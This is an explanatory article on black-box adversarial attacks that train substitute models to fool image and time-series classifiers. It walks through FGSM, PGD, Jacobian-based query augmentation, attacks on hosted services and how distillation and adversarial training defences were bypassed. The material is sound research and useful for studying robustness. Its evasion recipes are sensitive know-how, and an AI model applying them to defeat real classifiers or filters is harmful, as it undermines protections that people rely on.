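# Black-box attacks on image and time series classifiers through a trained substitute model

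## What the attacker can see, and why the substitute's architecture is chosen first

A black-box attack is an attempt to make a machine learning model produce wrong outputs without access to the model's internals. In one common form, the attacker sends inputs to the model under attack (the target model), records the outputs, and trains their own model, called the substitute, on the results. The attacker can inspect the substitute freely, so they use it to find small changes to an input that mislead the substitute and may also mislead the target. Researchers have tried this mostly on image classifiers and less often on classifiers of time series, such as sensor readings or brain signals.

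Before training a substitute, the attacker must choose its architecture, which is the type, number and size of its layers and how they connect. The attacker does not know the target's architecture, so the choice is partly a guess.

### Classifiers, budgets and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image is represented as a grid of numbers, with one per pixel or three per pixel in colour, and a time series as a row of measurements. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple functions to compute one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that is low when the correct class scores highly), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Training does not change the architecture, which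 the designer chooses beforehand.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds the condition that it should still resemble a valid input to a human. Most experiments enforce that condition with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel or time step. The attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, so the same ε allows more total change in a bigger input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, almost four times as many as the 784 in a greyscale digit of 28 by 28. The budget is also only a rough measure of what people notice. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that sliding a whole picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to the eye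 but counts as a large change pixel by pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why such small changes matter, starting from a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the sum by w·η. If every entry of η is +ε or −ε, with the same sign as the matching weight, then every entry increases the sum. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total increase is εmn. The combined effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size usually has very little effect, because its contributions to the sum cancel out on average.

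### Two attacks that follow the gradient

In a deep network, the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), rather than any single list of weights, gives the most damaging direction in which to change the input. For each pixel or time step, it gives the rate at which the loss L changes as that value increases, given the weights θ, the input x and the correct class y. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

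The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack raises each pixel by ε where an increase raises the loss and lowers it by ε where a decrease does. For a linear model, no other change of at most ε per pixel raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones, with ε at 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For a deep network, the step only approximates the most damaging change, though often well. With the same ε, one of their deeper networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

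Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, lightly adapted:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The method is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. A single step from the original input with α equal to ε is the fast gradient sign method. Repeating the step usually finds more damaging inputs because the gradient changes as the input moves. Mądry and colleagues tested whether a different starting point would help by running the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were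 close together, which suggests that an attacker using only gradients would not find much more damaging inputs.

Both formulas contain θ. Computing them takes the weights, and also the architecture, which determines how the weights combine.

### What stays hidden and what comes back

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, "black-box" when they have little or none, and "gray-box" when they have something in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. In the strict black-box case, the attacker doesn't know the architecture, the weights, or the training data. They see only what the target sends back, which varies considerably between systems. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 attacks on image classifiers by what each assumes the target sends back.

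With the least access, the attacker gets no answers at all. Someone writing malware to get past a victim's scanner may have no way of testing it against that scanner beforehand. With label-only access, the target returns just the winning class, as a face recognition tool does when it reports a match or a mismatch. Many commercial services return scores for a few of the likeliest classes. Google's image service, for example, uses tens of thousands of labels, and a full list would be of little use to ordinary customers. The most informative targets return a score for every class. Each input and its answer count as one query, and rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion may restrict how many queries the attacker makes. An attacker who has the model on their own hardware, locked inside an encrypted enclave, can query it without limit.

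More detailed outputs from the target make an attack stronger only if someone has worked out how to use them. Suya and colleagues adapted a leading score-based attack to a target that reveals only the score of its top class, and allowed 100,000 queries per attempt. The adapted attack clearly beat the earlier attack for that setting, but it usually lost to an attack that uses only labels.

The attacker's data also matters, but researchers report it less carefully. Training the substitute on the same images as the target gives the attacker a large advantage. So does using a public model that somebody else trained on those images, even if the attacker has none of them. In many results labelled "black-box", the attacker can't see the target's weights, but the substitute and target share training data, and this isn't made clear. Suya and colleagues therefore classify attacks that use ready-made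 models by how much those models' training data overlap with the target's. They found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this case the most realistic.

There is some disagreement about whether these attacks are a practical danger. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that a person who sends altered images to an online service mostly spoils the answers to their own requests. That is fair for a photo album, but less convincing for malware or junk mail, where the sender gains from the mistake. NIST records a junk mail case in which researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection system after training a substitute model of it.

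### Three ways around the missing gradient

The attacker queries the target for labels or scores on chosen inputs and trains their own substitute model on the answers. They then apply either gradient formula with the substitute's gradient in place of the target's, and send the resulting inputs to the target. An adversarial example transfers if it is made on one model and also misleads another. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the substitute that the target misclassifies. Only the substitute needs usable gradients, so this method can attack a decision tree as well as a neural network.

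A transfer-only attack uses existing models and sends the target no queries before the final input. Since the attacker gets no feedback, much of the work goes into finding a perturbation that doesn't depend on quirks specific to the substitute. Suya and colleagues list several techniques for this, including averaging gradients over many steps, randomly altering the image between steps, and attacking several models at once.

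Direct search needs no substitute model. If the target returns scores, the attacker can change one pixel value by a small amount h and divide the resulting change in loss by h to estimate that entry of the gradient. This takes many queries. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 values, so a single estimate of the gradient takes 120,001 queries, and an attack may need many such estimates. Later methods use fewer queries by changing many pixels together or by searching at random. If the target returns only labels, the attacker can start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it step by step towards the original, keeping it misclassified. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers have also used direct search on time series classifiers.

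Direct search needs queries for every new input, while a substitute needs them only for training, after which the attacker can use it to generate as many adversarial examples as they want. Hybrid attacks combine the two, for example by starting a direct search from an input that already misleads a substitute. Only direct search lets the attacker avoid choosing an architecture. In a transfer-only attack, they pick from the designs that others have trained and released, while an attacker who trains a substitute must choose the design themselves.

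### Why the architecture comes before the training

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, set out a sequence of steps that most later attacks with trained substitutes resemble, and tested it on a digit classifier run by the company MetaMind. They assumed label-only access. (NIST's report describes their queries as score-based, but the paper explicitly limits the attacker to labels.) The attacker first collects a small set of inputs of the kind the target classifies, such as ten images of each digit. The attacker then chooses the substitute's architecture before querying the target for labels and training the substitute on them. The querying and training are repeated several times, with new inputs derived from the current substitute, and the attacker then uses the final substitute to make adversarial examples. The paper's pseudocode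 defines the architecture in line 1, before the loop, and nothing inside the loop changes it.

The attacker has to choose the substitute's architecture before training because the architecture determines which weights there are to adjust. The target's answers reveal little about which architecture to choose, since the label "7" is the same whether it comes from a network of three layers or of fifty. But the attacker knows the type of input and the list of classes, which narrows the options. For images, Papernot and colleagues recommend a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so processes neighbouring pixels together.

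Beyond that, published advice differs. Papernot and colleagues did not regard the architecture as the main obstacle, and suggested that an attacker could train several substitutes and keep whichever attacks best, though finding that out takes further queries to the target. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend following the target's architecture where it is known, for example by using a transformer (a network built around comparisons between all parts of its input) as the substitute for another transformer. Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, report that attackers usually pick a substitute much more powerful than the target. These last two approaches would lead to opposite choices if the target were a small, old-fashioned classifier.

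Training cannot overcome the limits of the chosen architecture, because it adjusts only the weights, and the architecture determines which functions those weights can produce. If the architecture has no path from some part of the input to the score, more queries will not create one. A second difficulty is less obvious but probably more important in practice. Training on labels rewards the substitute for matching the target's answers at the queried inputs, but the attack depends on how the answers change when the input moves away from those inputs.

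### Same labels, different gradients

The problem appears even in a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Suppose all the available data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The target answers "positive" or "negative" according to the sign of x₁ + x₂, while the attacker's chosen substitute uses only the sign of x₁. The two models agree everywhere on the line, so the copy is perfect by the usual measure, agreement on labels.

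Both models label the point (0.2, 0.2) positive. The substitute's score depends only on x₁, so its gradient has no component along x₂, and the fast gradient sign method with a budget of ε = 0.3 moves the input to (−0.1, 0.2). The substitute labels this new point negative, but the target's score is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the target still labels it positive and the attack fails.

If the attacker had instead chosen an architecture that forces equal weight on both inputs, the substitute's gradient would point along both, and the same method would move the point to (−0.1, −0.1). Both the substitute and the target would classify that point as negative.

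A design that leaves both weights free is a gamble. Any pair of weights with a positive sum gives the right label everywhere on the line, including the pair 3 and −1, which is worse than ignoring x₂ altogether:

| Substitute's score | Input after the step | Substitute's new score | Target's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3x₁ − x₂ | (−0.1, 0.5) | −0.8 | 0.4 |

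More data from the line would not separate these three, but a query off the line would. The target labels (−0.1, 0.2) "positive", which contradicts the substitute that uses x₁ alone. A substitute with free weights could learn from this correction. One with no connection to x₂ could only get the point right by shifting its threshold, and it would then misclassify (−0.1, −0.1), which is on the line. Well-chosen queries can therefore make up for missing data, but they cannot add a connection that the substitute's architecture lacks.

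A substitute can therefore match the target's labels without matching its gradients, and transfer depends on the gradients. The match need not be perfect. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the perturbation must have a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss (roughly, the two must point in the same general direction), and ε must be large enough. In the example, the attack using the substitute that relies on x₁ alone succeeds once ε exceeds 0.4, twice the value needed with the equal-weight substitute. With weights of 3 and −1, the step is at right angles to the target's gradient, so the attack fails at any ε.

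Real networks are not linear, so the argument applies to them only in part. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version. It found that the two lie in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. This is evidence against linearity as a full explanation of adversarial examples, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that two models with similar gradients will produce similar perturbations.

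There is direct evidence for this. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the input gradients of their digit substitutes with those of the target, because two models with identical signs would produce the same one-step perturbation. A chi-squared test, which measures how far two sets of outcomes are from being independent, gave values between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes and 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and it grew as training went on. Substitutes with lower transfer rates also matched the target's signs on fewer pixels. However, the test value is a poor guide to transfer, because the substitute with the same architecture as the target had the lowest value of the substitutes but transferred best.

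### Two cautions about reported rates

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer, which on a thousand-class model means any of 999 classes. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, and that is much harder to carry over from one model to another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested both on large image classifiers in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Untargeted examples that transferred were easy to find, but targeted examples made with the methods available then almost never kept their chosen label on the second model. A large proportion did when they were made on several substitutes at once. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same, so a high success rate against a yes-or-no classifier may not indicate how well targeted attacks transfer when there are more classes.

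The other caution is that a reported success rate may include mistakes the target would have made anyway. Suya and colleagues note that the evaluations they surveyed count only inputs that the target classifies correctly before the attack. Papernot and colleagues instead altered all 10,000 MNIST test images and reported the share that the target then misclassified. MetaMind's classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.97%, so roughly 5% of digits would have counted as successes without an attack. This hardly matters when the reported rate is above 80%, but on harder tasks the original mistakes can account for most of the result. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of clean recordings correctly and misclassifies 40% of the altered ones. If its original mistakes all persist, the attack has overturned 10 of every 70 correct answers, a success rate of about 14%.

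## A digit classifier run by MetaMind: an early attack through a trained substitute

MetaMind offered deep learning as an online service. A customer uploaded labelled examples, the company automatically trained a network on them, and the customer could send new inputs and receive labels. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 training images from MNIST and had a finished classifier after 36 hours. They had no control over the training, and they tried to fool the classifier using only the labels it returned.

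*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, lists this as the original transfer attack, though part of the idea is older. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files through a substitute. They recommended training the substitute on the target's own labels wherever the attacker could get them. Their attacker knew the target's classifier type and had a collection of similar data. Papernot and colleagues assumed no knowledge of the classifier type, cut the data to about a hundred images, and attacked a network on another company's servers.

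### From 100 digits to 6,400 queries

With unlimited queries, an attacker could copy any classifier by asking for the label of every possible input. This is impractical even for small images, so the attacker has to choose which inputs to send. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit could only be black or white, there would still be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶.

Papernot and colleagues tried querying the target with Gaussian noise, but the substitutes they trained on its answers failed to learn. They think this is because noise does not resemble the inputs the target was built for. A digit classifier has to give one of its ten labels even to a picture of static, but that label reveals little about where the classifier separates 3s from 8s.

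They therefore started with real digits and derived the other queries from them. The attacker sends the starting set to the target, trains the chosen architecture on the labels that come back, and then makes one new input from each existing one:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {x + λ · sign(J(x)[y]) : x ∈ Sₖ}

Here Sₖ is the set of inputs in round k, and y is the label that the target gave to x. J(x) is the substitute's Jacobian, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the score of that class changes as that pixel gets brighter. The formula takes the signs of the entries in the row for class y and multiplies them by a step size λ, which was 0.1 in these experiments. A pixel value of 0.4 becomes 0.5 if brightening the pixel raises the substitute's score for class y, or 0.3 if brightening it lowers the score. Papernot and colleagues call the procedure Jacobian-based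 dataset augmentation.

The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but here the altered image is a query to the target and does not have to fool any model. With the plus sign, the step raises the substitute's score for the label that the target gave. The rationale is that new labels are most useful along the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest. If the target's label for the new image differs from the substitute's, the next round of training can correct the substitute there. The attacker labels the new images by querying the target, retrains the substitute from scratch on the enlarged set, and repeats.

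The substitute is meant to reproduce the target's decision boundaries, the places where a small change in input switches the label. An adversarial example has to cross one of these boundaries, so a substitute that has them roughly right near ordinary digits is useful even if it classifies digits poorly.

Each round doubles the set, and only the new half needs labels. Starting from 100 images, six rounds therefore take 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries in total, including the labels for the starting set. Starting from 150 takes 9,600. MetaMind used 50,000 labelled images to build the target.

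Recovering a model's exact weights takes far more queries than training a substitute. Papernot and colleagues cite an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that took 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network. Their own substitutes had over 100,000 parameters but, with later refinements, took 2,000 queries to train, because the parameters did not have to match the target's.

### Two substitutes for one target

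Papernot and colleagues built two substitutes for MetaMind's classifier, both with a standard design of two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 200 units. For one, they started with 150 images from the MNIST test set, which MetaMind had not seen. For the other, they wrote 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, ten of each, in case the attack worked only because the MNIST training and test images were so similar. They measured the accuracy of both on the remaining 9,850 test images:

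| Starting set | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images | 24.86% | 41.37% | 65.38% | 74.86% | 80.36% | 79.18% | 81.20% |
| 100 trackpad digits | 18.70% | 19.89% | 29.79% | 36.87% | 40.64% | 56.95% | 67.00% |

Both substitutes classified digits poorly. Papernot and colleagues then applied the fast gradient sign method to all 10,000 test images, using each substitute's gradient, and sent the altered images to MetaMind. With ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24% of the images made on the MNIST-based substitute and 78.72% of those made on the trackpad one. The substitutes' accuracies differed by 14 percentage points, but their transfer rates differed by less than 6. With ε = 0.2, the trackpad substitute's images transferred slightly better. An attacker could evidently train a usable substitute by drawing digits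 by hand, without any image from the target's dataset.

The target's mistakes fell mostly into a few classes. With ε = 0.25, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and with larger values of ε it labelled most digits as 4 or 8. The attack was untargeted, so the attacker could cause a wrong label but had little control over which one.

Papernot and colleagues also tried a second way of making adversarial examples, which changes a few pixels a lot. For a chosen wrong class, it finds pixels where an increase raises that class's score and lowers the combined score of all the others. It ranks these pixels by the product of the two rates and changes the highest-ranked ones. Against a digit classifier the researchers had trained themselves, changing 56 of the 784 pixels by the full brightness range gave an average transfer rate of 14.70% across their substitutes, and changing 224 pixels gave 55.53%.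 For the same total amount of change, the two methods performed about equally well, so an attacker could choose whichever kind of change people were less likely to notice.

### Traffic signs

The next test used colour photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Papernot and colleagues trained the target classifier on their own machine with 35,000 images. Because each colour image contains more numbers than a digit image, they gave the substitutes larger starting sets of 500 or 1,000 images. At least 98.98% of the adversarial examples fooled the substitute used to make them. With ε = 0.3, between 64.24% and 69.03% also fooled the target.

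Two of the three substitutes had the same architecture and differed only in their starting sets. The one that started from 1,000 images reached 71.42% accuracy, and the one that started from 500 reached 60.12%. Adversarial examples made with the less accurate substitute transferred as well or better. This is cleaner evidence than the MetaMind comparison that accuracy predicts transfer poorly, although it comes from only one pair of models.

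The number of queries is less impressive. After six doublings, 1,000 starting images become 64,000 queries, nearly twice the number of labelled images used to train the target. The attacker avoids labelling a large dataset but has to get the labels from the target, which could be difficult if the service charges for queries or limits them.

### Slowing the growth in queries

Papernot and colleagues let the set double only for the first d rounds. In each later round, they derived new inputs from just m of the existing ones, chosen by reservoir sampling, which goes through a list of any length once and gives every item the same chance of selection. Starting from n inputs, k rounds then take n · 2ᵈ + m(k − d) queries instead of n · 2ᵏ, because each round after the first d adds only m. With 100 starting inputs, three rounds of doubling and samples of 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries,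 compared with 102,400 if the set doubled every round.

A second refinement reverses the sign of the step λ every few rounds. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond the valid brightness range, and the program has to cut them back. It may also help because a reversed step lowers the substitute's score for the target's label, which moves the image towards a boundary, where the substitute needs labels. After nine rounds, a plain substitute for a digit network matched its target's labels on 78.01% of test images. Reversing the sign raised this to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90% but required far fewer queries than the plain version.

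It is unclear whether the Jacobian step is a particularly good way to choose queries. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) noted that nobody had compared it with established methods from active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* (2018) replaces the fixed step with full attacks on the current substitute, so that each new query crosses one of the substitute's boundaries. The paper argues that such queries reveal more about where the target's boundaries lie.

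### Models hosted by Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues next tested whether the attack required the target to be a deep network. They uploaded MNIST to Amazon's and Google's machine learning services, which trained classifiers with accuracies of 92.17% and 92%, respectively. Neither company claimed that its service used only deep learning. Amazon's classifier returned probabilities as well as labels, but the researchers discarded the probabilities so that the attack used only labels.

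For each service they trained two substitutes, a deep network and a much simpler logistic regression model, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per class. All the substitutes began with 100 test images. The table shows the share of 10,000 digits altered with ε = 0.3 that each service misclassified. The rows with 2,000 queries are for attacks that used both refinements.

| Target | Queries | Network substitute | Logistic regression substitute |
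|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon | 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
| Google | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google | 2,000 | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The rates include the roughly 8% of digits that both classifiers got wrong without an attack. With 800 queries, logistic regression did better than the deep network against both targets. Amazon's service also used logistic regression, according to its documentation, which may explain the result there. Papernot and colleagues could not find out what Google used. With more queries, the advantage disappeared for Amazon, while for Google the lead alternated between the two substitutes. Papernot and colleagues also compared several network designs on digits and judged that the choice had a limited effect.

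### Defences that hide the gradient

The researchers also attacked classifiers with defences. One defence, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking, leaves an attacker with no useful gradient to follow. A classifier with a single input shows why this may not help. Suppose its output is exactly 0 for any input below 0.5 and exactly 1 for any input above. The gradient is zero on both sides and gives the attacker no direction, but the label still changes at 0.5. A smooth substitute trained on those labels slopes upwards through 0.5, and its gradient points towards the threshold.

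Defensive distillation, which some of the same researchers had proposed earlier, works partly in this way. The defender trains a network on the class probabilities of an earlier network, softened by a setting called the temperature. The resulting network has very small gradients near its training images, which makes it hard to find directions of attack from them. Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed with the distilled network's own gradient but succeeded at every temperature with the gradient of an ordinary substitute, so the distilled networks were still vulnerable.

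They got a more mixed result with adversarial training, in which the defender adds adversarial examples to each batch of training data. For digit classifiers on their own machine, they compared attacks using the target's gradient with attacks through a substitute:

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success with the target's gradient | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
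| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attack should normally work better with the target's own gradient than with a substitute's. In the first two rows it worked much worse, which suggests that training with small perturbations had mostly flattened the target's gradient. Training with larger perturbations stopped the attack at ε = 0.3. Papernot and colleagues conclude that defenders should aim for robustness to changes of a definite size, because robustness to tiny changes can be an illusion. However, they tested only the single-step attack, so the low figures do not show that the classifier would have withstood an attack with many steps.

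Google's service did not allow proper adversarial training, so the researchers added a large batch of adversarial examples to the training data and had the service build a new model. According to the companion paper *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), adversarial examples from a new substitute fooled this model 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017), researchers trained substitute digit classifiers from 100 labelled images. They found that adversarial training gave some resistance to an attacker who could not query the target, but that transfer rates rose when the attacker could query it.

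Papernot and colleagues doubted that watching for suspicious queries would stop the attack, because several users could divide the queries among themselves. They expected that larger inputs and more complex models would at least increase the number of queries the attack needed.

### How far the result carries

Papernot and colleagues called the MetaMind test a "real-world and properly-blinded evaluation". "Properly-blinded" is fair, since they could not look inside the model, but "real-world" needs qualifying because they had trained all three hosted targets through their own accounts, on a public dataset they chose. They informed the companies of the attack, but they had not attacked anything the companies used themselves. The experiment showed that three commercial services, given MNIST and default settings, produced models that were easy to fool.

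MNIST is also an easy setting for the attacker. The images are small, there are only ten classes, and anyone can draw a plausible starting set. Biggio and Roli objected more generally to the claim that such attackers have no knowledge of the target. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and, if the task is to recognise animals, that the training data contained pictures of animals.

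The budget matters even more. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can turn a black background pixel almost a third of the way to white. Papernot and colleagues say that people can still read the digits, but Li, Bradshaw and Sharma describe the distortion at that level as significant in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2019). Both can be right, since a digit can be legible and obviously altered. Smaller budgets were much less effective. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier they had trained themselves, using a substitute with the same architecture, the transfer rate was 85.22% with ε = 0.5 and only 22.35% with ε = 0.25.

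Later researchers treated the attack as a starting point with clear limits. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes it as an untargeted attack on a service that Papernot and colleagues had trained on small datasets. The paper contrasts it with the attack by Liu and colleagues on Clarifai, a commercial image service whose model and training data the attackers did not know. Clarifai was a harder test, and only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. In *ZOO* (2017), Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported that estimating the target's gradient directly was significantly more successful than using a substitute. But their attacker received a score for every class, so the comparison is unfair to a method that needs only labels.

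The attack has also done badly against some defended targets. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) ran it against four such targets, using 150 starting images and six rounds. One was a digit classifier that blanks out a random half of the pixels in every input. With ε = 0.25, the attack fooled it in 47 of 100 cases, where success meant that the classifier was wrong in most of 100 repeated trials. Another target combined a digit classifier with a detector for altered images. With ε = 0.5, 92 of 100 images fooled the classifier, but the detector caught all 92. On a defended classifier of small colour photographs, the success rate was 1% with ε = 8/255. It reached 69% only with ε = 64/255, a change so large that people could no longer recognise the pictures.

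Hashemi and colleagues' own method trains the substitute on the target's raw class scores, and it fooled the pixel-blanking classifier in 94 of 100 cases with the same ε. Their attack had other advantages besides access to the scores, which they credit for this result. It trained the substitute on 70,000 inputs, compared with the 9,600 produced by doubling 150 starting images six times, and it repeatedly tested each adversarial example on the target while improving it.

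Li and colleagues ran a close variant of the original algorithm with many more queries and still got weak transfer. Their targets were generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like and choose the class under which the input is most probable. Starting from 2,000 MNIST images, they made 64,000 queries and trained substitutes that were about 96% accurate, far better than the ones used against MetaMind. Projected gradient descent with ε up to 0.3 fooled these substitutes almost every time, yet the targets still classified between 56% and 69% of the altered digits correctly. When Li and colleagues used the targets' own gradients instead, accuracy fell to between 6% and 31%. The targets' gradients could therefore be used to fool them, but the substitutes had not learned the directions needed to do so.

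## Early tests of whether the substitute's design matters

Papernot and colleagues tested the effect of the substitute's architecture by training nine designs against the same digit classifier. They built this target on their own machine to limit their queries to MetaMind, so they knew its architecture. The target had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives the whole output of the previous layer. One substitute had the same design as the target, and the other eight differed in the number, size or type of their layers.

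Each substitute started with 150 MNIST images and went through six rounds of querying and retraining, for a total of 9,600 queries. The researchers then used each substitute to alter digits with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.4. The table lists the designs in order of transfer rate, labeled with the paper's letters. It leaves out the final layer, which has one unit per digit in every design.

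| Design | Convolutional layers (filters) | Fully connected layers (units) | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 6 | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (same as target) | 32, 64 | 200, 200 | 30.50% | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| L | 32 | 1,000, 200 | 67.73% | 75.43% | 65.95% |
| F | 32, 64 | 200 | 68.67% | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| H | 32 | 200, 200 | 56.70% | 74.67% | 63.44% |
| M | 32 | 200, 200 (sigmoid) | 62.64% | 76.04% | 62.00% |
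| G | 32, 64 | none | 72.88% | 78.31% | 61.17% |
| K | none | 1,000, 500, 200 | 58.53% | 70.75% | 54.45% |
| J | none | 1,000, 200 | 64.39% | 68.99% | 47.03% |
| I | none | 200, 200, 200 | 57.68% | 71.25% | 43.48% |

Some pairs of designs differ in only one respect. L and J have the same fully connected layers, but L also has a convolutional layer, and its transfer rate was 19 points higher. F is the target's design with one fully connected layer removed, and its rate was 11 points lower than the full design's. H and M differ only in the activation function of their fully connected units (M uses the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve), and their rates were less than 2 points apart.

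### Two readings of a 32-point spread

Papernot and colleagues concluded that the choice of architecture had a limited impact on transfer, and some of their results support this. The five convolutional designs that did not copy the target had transfer rates within 5 percentage points of each other, and anyone who followed the paper's advice to use a convolutional network for images would probably have picked a similar design. When the researchers raised ε further, transfer rates for the eight designs that differed from the target levelled off at between 72.24% and 80.21%. The three traffic sign substitutes, all convolutional and none a copy of the target's design, also had transfer rates within 5 points of each other at ε = 0.3.

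However, the best and worst designs differ by 32 points at ε = 0.4. The gap narrows at larger ε, but Papernot and colleagues advise against those values because people would notice the changes. The copy of the target's architecture beat every other design by almost 10 points or more, and an attacker who doesn't know that architecture could copy it only by luck. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view to Papernot and colleagues, that the substitute's architecture "fundamentally determines" the potential for success, though it covers model copying in general.

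The results support a narrower claim than the paper's. Among convolutional substitutes, design details made little difference unless they matched the target's exactly, but substitutes without convolution were much less effective.

### Varying the target as well

The nine-design test had only one target and produced one figure per design, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, also varied the target and ran each attack ten times. They used five designs of digit classifier, with one to five layers. The one-layer model computes one weighted sum per class, and the two-layer model adds a fully connected layer of 200 units. The other three add one, two or three convolutional layers to the two-layer model. Each design served both as a target and as a substitute for all five targets.

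The attack took several small steps within a budget of 64/255, or about 0.25. Juuti and colleagues give the results for mismatched pairs as percentage changes from the matched pair. Converted into transfer rates, they are:

| Target | 1-layer substitute | 2-layer | 3-layer | 4-layer | 5-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 99% | 99% | 65% | 53% | 61% |
| 2 layers | 19% | 65% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
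| 3 layers | 12% | 12% | 78% | 40% | 37% |
| 4 layers | 10% | 15% | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 layers | 5% | 5% | 11% | 17% | 16% |

In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, the transfer rate was lower than with a substitute of the target's own design. Two of these differences were under 1%, too small to matter much, but in the other 17 pairs the rate fell by about a quarter or more. With a one-layer substitute, the attack on the four-layer target was hardly better than random noise of the same size, which fooled a target of that design 7.5% of the time.

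These losses are larger than the ones Papernot and colleagues found, perhaps because the perturbation budget (ε) was smaller. A large ε can make up for a substitute whose gradient is only roughly aligned with the target's, so architecture will tend to seem less important than it is in a test at ε = 0.4.

The substitute's architecture mattered, but Juuti and colleagues raised the untargeted transfer rate on digits from 56.2% to 87.7% without changing it. They chose better training settings and generated queries differently. An attacker who cannot find out the target's architecture may therefore gain as much from these changes as from a better guess at it.

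### How the architecture affects the queries

In the algorithm used against MetaMind, the substitute's architecture limits the functions that training can produce, as it would with any fixed set of labelled images. It also affects which images the attacker sends to the target, because the algorithm creates each new query by following the current substitute's gradient.

If the substitute is a logistic regression with two classes, the gradient of its score for a given class has the same signs at every input, so the program shifts all images with the same label in the same pattern. A convolutional network's gradient varies from image to image, so the shifts vary too. Two substitutes of different designs can therefore start with the same 150 digits and produce different queries from the first round onwards. After six rounds, each training set has 9,600 images, and the two sets may share only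 the original 150.

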